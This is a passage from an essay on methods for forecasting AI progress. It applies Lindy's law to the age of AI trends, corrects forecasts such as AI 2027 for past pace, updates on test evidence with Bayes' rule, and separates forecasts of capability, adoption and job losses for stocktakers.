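### Set a default from how long the trend has lasted

The consultant's claim depends on AI continuing to improve until the end of 2028. Someone who knows nothing about the causes of the improvement can still use Lindy's law to estimate roughly how likely it is to continue that long.

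Suppose a trend has lasted t years so far and will last T years in all. If the present is not a special moment in its life, the fraction that has already passed, t/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than x further years only if T is greater than t + x, which is the same as t/T being less than t/(t + x). The chance of that is t/(t + x), so

probability that the trend ends within x more years = x/(t + x)

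The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, which is one-third to three times its age at the time. It came down 20 years later.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the law to AI by dating the current trend from 2019. That makes the trend seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. Other starting dates are just as easy to defend. The table uses Alexander's date and some of the landmarks listed in the blog's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

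| Start of the trend | Age in December 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.25 years | 47% |

The starting date matters because age is the only evidence in the formula. The dates also belong to different trends. A forecast that depends on reinforcement learning for reasoning continuing to produce gains should use 2024, while the consultant only needs models to keep improving by some method, so an older trend fits. Anyone who picks the date after seeing the table can choose one that gives the answer they want. The 22% also includes the chance that the trend ends by speeding up, since Alexander applies the law to any change in the trend's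 shape.

If x equals t, the formula gives 50%, so the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is another seven years. The mean is infinite because very long lives remain too likely. The trend has a 10% chance of lasting at least 63 more years and a 1% chance of lasting at least 693. The mean is the sum of the chances of surviving to each future moment. The period until the trend is 70 years old adds about 16 years to that sum, the period from 70 to 700 adds another 16, and every further tenfold increase in age adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit.

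Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, which is true of the median but not the mean. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that the median and mean versions of the law are incompatible. If the mean remaining life equals the trend's age, t, the chance of surviving another x years is the square of t/(t + x), and the chance of this trend ending within two years rises from 22% to 40%.

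Ord also shows that a trend can follow Lindy's law without becoming any sturdier. Suppose it has a fixed but unknown chance of ending each year. Each year it survives makes the high values less likely. If all values from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, then after seven years the chance that it ends within the next two is 20%, close to the 22% from the other derivation.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that Gott's argument works only for someone who doesn't yet know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the forecast should depend on how long such things usually last. Caves collected the ages of 24 pet dogs and, for each of the six over ten, offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of living that long, but Gott declined the bets. Caves would have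 won all six. He concludes that the formula suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

AI has some identifiable time scales, such as how long it takes to build chip factories and power stations. If Todd is right that bottlenecks will begin around 2028, the risk of a slowdown in 2027 is lower than Lindy's law implies, and the risk afterwards is higher. The 22% is therefore a default for people who have no model of when bottlenecks will begin or don't trust the available models.

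### Correct for the forecaster's record

Suppose the consultant's best guess is that a model will pass the test in 24 months, but progress has so far run at 75% of the pace they predicted. Dividing 24 by 0.75 gives 32 months, which moves the estimate to August 2029, eight months after the deadline.

Kokotajlo applies the same method to *AI 2027* in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He estimates when AI will become so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up the AI. The scenario's dates imply mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the predicted pace, and early 2028 if it continues at 60%. The group's full range of 70% to 90% would stretch the consultant's 24 months to between 27 and 34.

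The correction is misleading when forecasters have already made it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 early in the year. In August he moved it a month earlier to account for the 75%, so stretching his latest forecast by a third would apply the correction twice.

The measured pace can also be misleading. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI makes programmers 1.4 times as fast and expects 1.8 times a year later. If better research then shows that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.5, progress was as fast as predicted, but comparing 1.5 with the old estimate of 1.4 makes it look only a quarter as fast. *AI 2027* had a similar problem. Lifland and Kokotajlo later lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, which is the main reason this part of the scenario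 looks slow. The average pace also depends on which predictions are included, and seven of their 15 individual predictions were about computing power.

A single percentage also assumes that the pace will stay the same. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario would reach fully automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing and research staff, those dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Some predictions can't be adjusted for pace at all, because they depend on a decision. China hadn't merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and its government may never decide to.

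### Update on evidence

People who disagree about a flaw often disagree about whether it is one of degree, which more of the usual improvements will remove, or one of kind, which needs a new sort of system. Suppose someone thinks that the two are equally likely for miscounting. Then a new model makes half as many mistakes as the previous one on shelf photographs that nobody had published. If this result had a probability of 0.8 for a flaw of degree and 0.3 for a flaw of kind, Bayes' rule gives

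(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

The ratio of 0.8 to 0.3 measures the strength of the evidence. If the photographs had been public, the developer might have trained on them, and the result would be nearly as likely even if the flaw were one of kind. Raising the 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the answer to 53%, so the result would hardly matter.

It is best to write down both likelihoods before the test, because it is tempting to adjust them afterwards. They also determine how much a failure should lower the probability of a flaw of degree. If the improvement doesn't appear, the likelihoods of that result are 0.2 and 0.7, and the probability falls from 50% to 22%. Someone who would become more confident after a success but no less confident after a failure isn't treating the test as evidence.

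The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach 40% after the good result, and an optimist who began at 80% would reach 91%. Williams argues that drastic change is rare, so people should begin with a low probability for claims of imminent superintelligence. Someone who began at 1% would need five results this strong to pass 50%. Those results would have to be independent of one another, so five benchmark scores from the same model would not be enough.

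For the consultant's claim, Lindy's law gives a 78% chance that the trend continues through 2028, and the test result gives a 73% chance that the flaw is a matter of degree. If success requires both, and they are independent, its probability is at most 57%. The corrected forecast suggests a lower probability, because its best guess falls after the deadline. A reasonable estimate might be 45%.

### Forecast capability, adoption and employment separately

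The consultant also predicted that stocktakers would lose their jobs, and judging that prediction requires two more estimates. Suppose that if a model passes the test, there is a 40% chance that a quarter of large retailers will use such a system for most of their stocktaking by the end of 2030. Suppose also that if they do, there is a 50% chance that the number of stocktakers will fall by at least 20% more than employment in similar shop jobs. The probability of all three is 0.45 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 9%.

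Firms sometimes adopt AI that does the work worse than people, so jobs could be lost even if no model passes the test. Suppose that in that case there is a 10% chance that retailers adopt such a system, and the same 50% chance of job losses if they do. This adds 0.55 × 0.10 × 0.50, or about 3 percentage points. The total is about 12%, far below the 45% for capability. Someone who heard only that AI would probably learn to count might have guessed a much higher figure.

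Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay is hard to estimate from history. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But rapid adoption doesn't show that effects on productivity or jobs will come as quickly.

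### Is wider uncertainty enough?

Past forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. When the early and late errors balance, they justify wider uncertainty but no correction. Suppose five events that a forecaster expected in 24 months took 12, 16, 24, 36 and 48 months. The median is still 24, so the estimate needs no correction, but the forecaster's next "24 months" should mean roughly one to four years. If all five had taken between 30 and 36 months, a later date would make sense, although five errors would all fall on the same side one time in 16 even if early and late errors were equally likely and independent.

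The objection is therefore strong against correcting AI forecasts as a whole, but weaker against correcting one person's forecasts on one kind of question. Ord adds in *Broad Timelines* that informed people disagree so much about advanced AI that nobody should have a narrow range of dates. Kokotajlo is known for predicting early dates, but his forecast for when AI will match top experts at virtually all mental tasks is very broad. He considers 2028 the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that it will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

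A wide range of plausible dates should still affect what people do. Ord compares officials who pick whichever plausible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

### When the next stage differs from the last

A forecaster's record is useful only if the future resembles the period in which the forecaster earned it. Nardo argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations by extending technical trends, while the course of AI will increasingly depend on things like whether job losses cause a populist backlash or whether the United States and China negotiate. Forecasters can't answer such questions by extending trends. Their records also wouldn't show how well they can predict a sharp speed-up once AI does most AI research.

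This objection undermines Lindy's law and the correction for pace, since both rely on the past. It weakens a clearly stated claim or an update on new evidence much less. One response is to mix in a cruder estimate. If the record suggests 45%, and someone who ignored it would say 25%, weights of three quarters and one quarter give 40%. Brendan Halstead, who works with Kokotajlo and Lifland, made a similar adjustment in August. Their model gave a 70% chance of the coding milestone by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of.

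It also helps to decide in advance which events would make the old record a poor guide. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or that does more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to reconsider forecasts that put AGI far in the future. For stocktakers, a comparable sign would be a large retailer cancelling its contract with a stocktaking firm. That would be better evidence about jobs than any score on a counting test.
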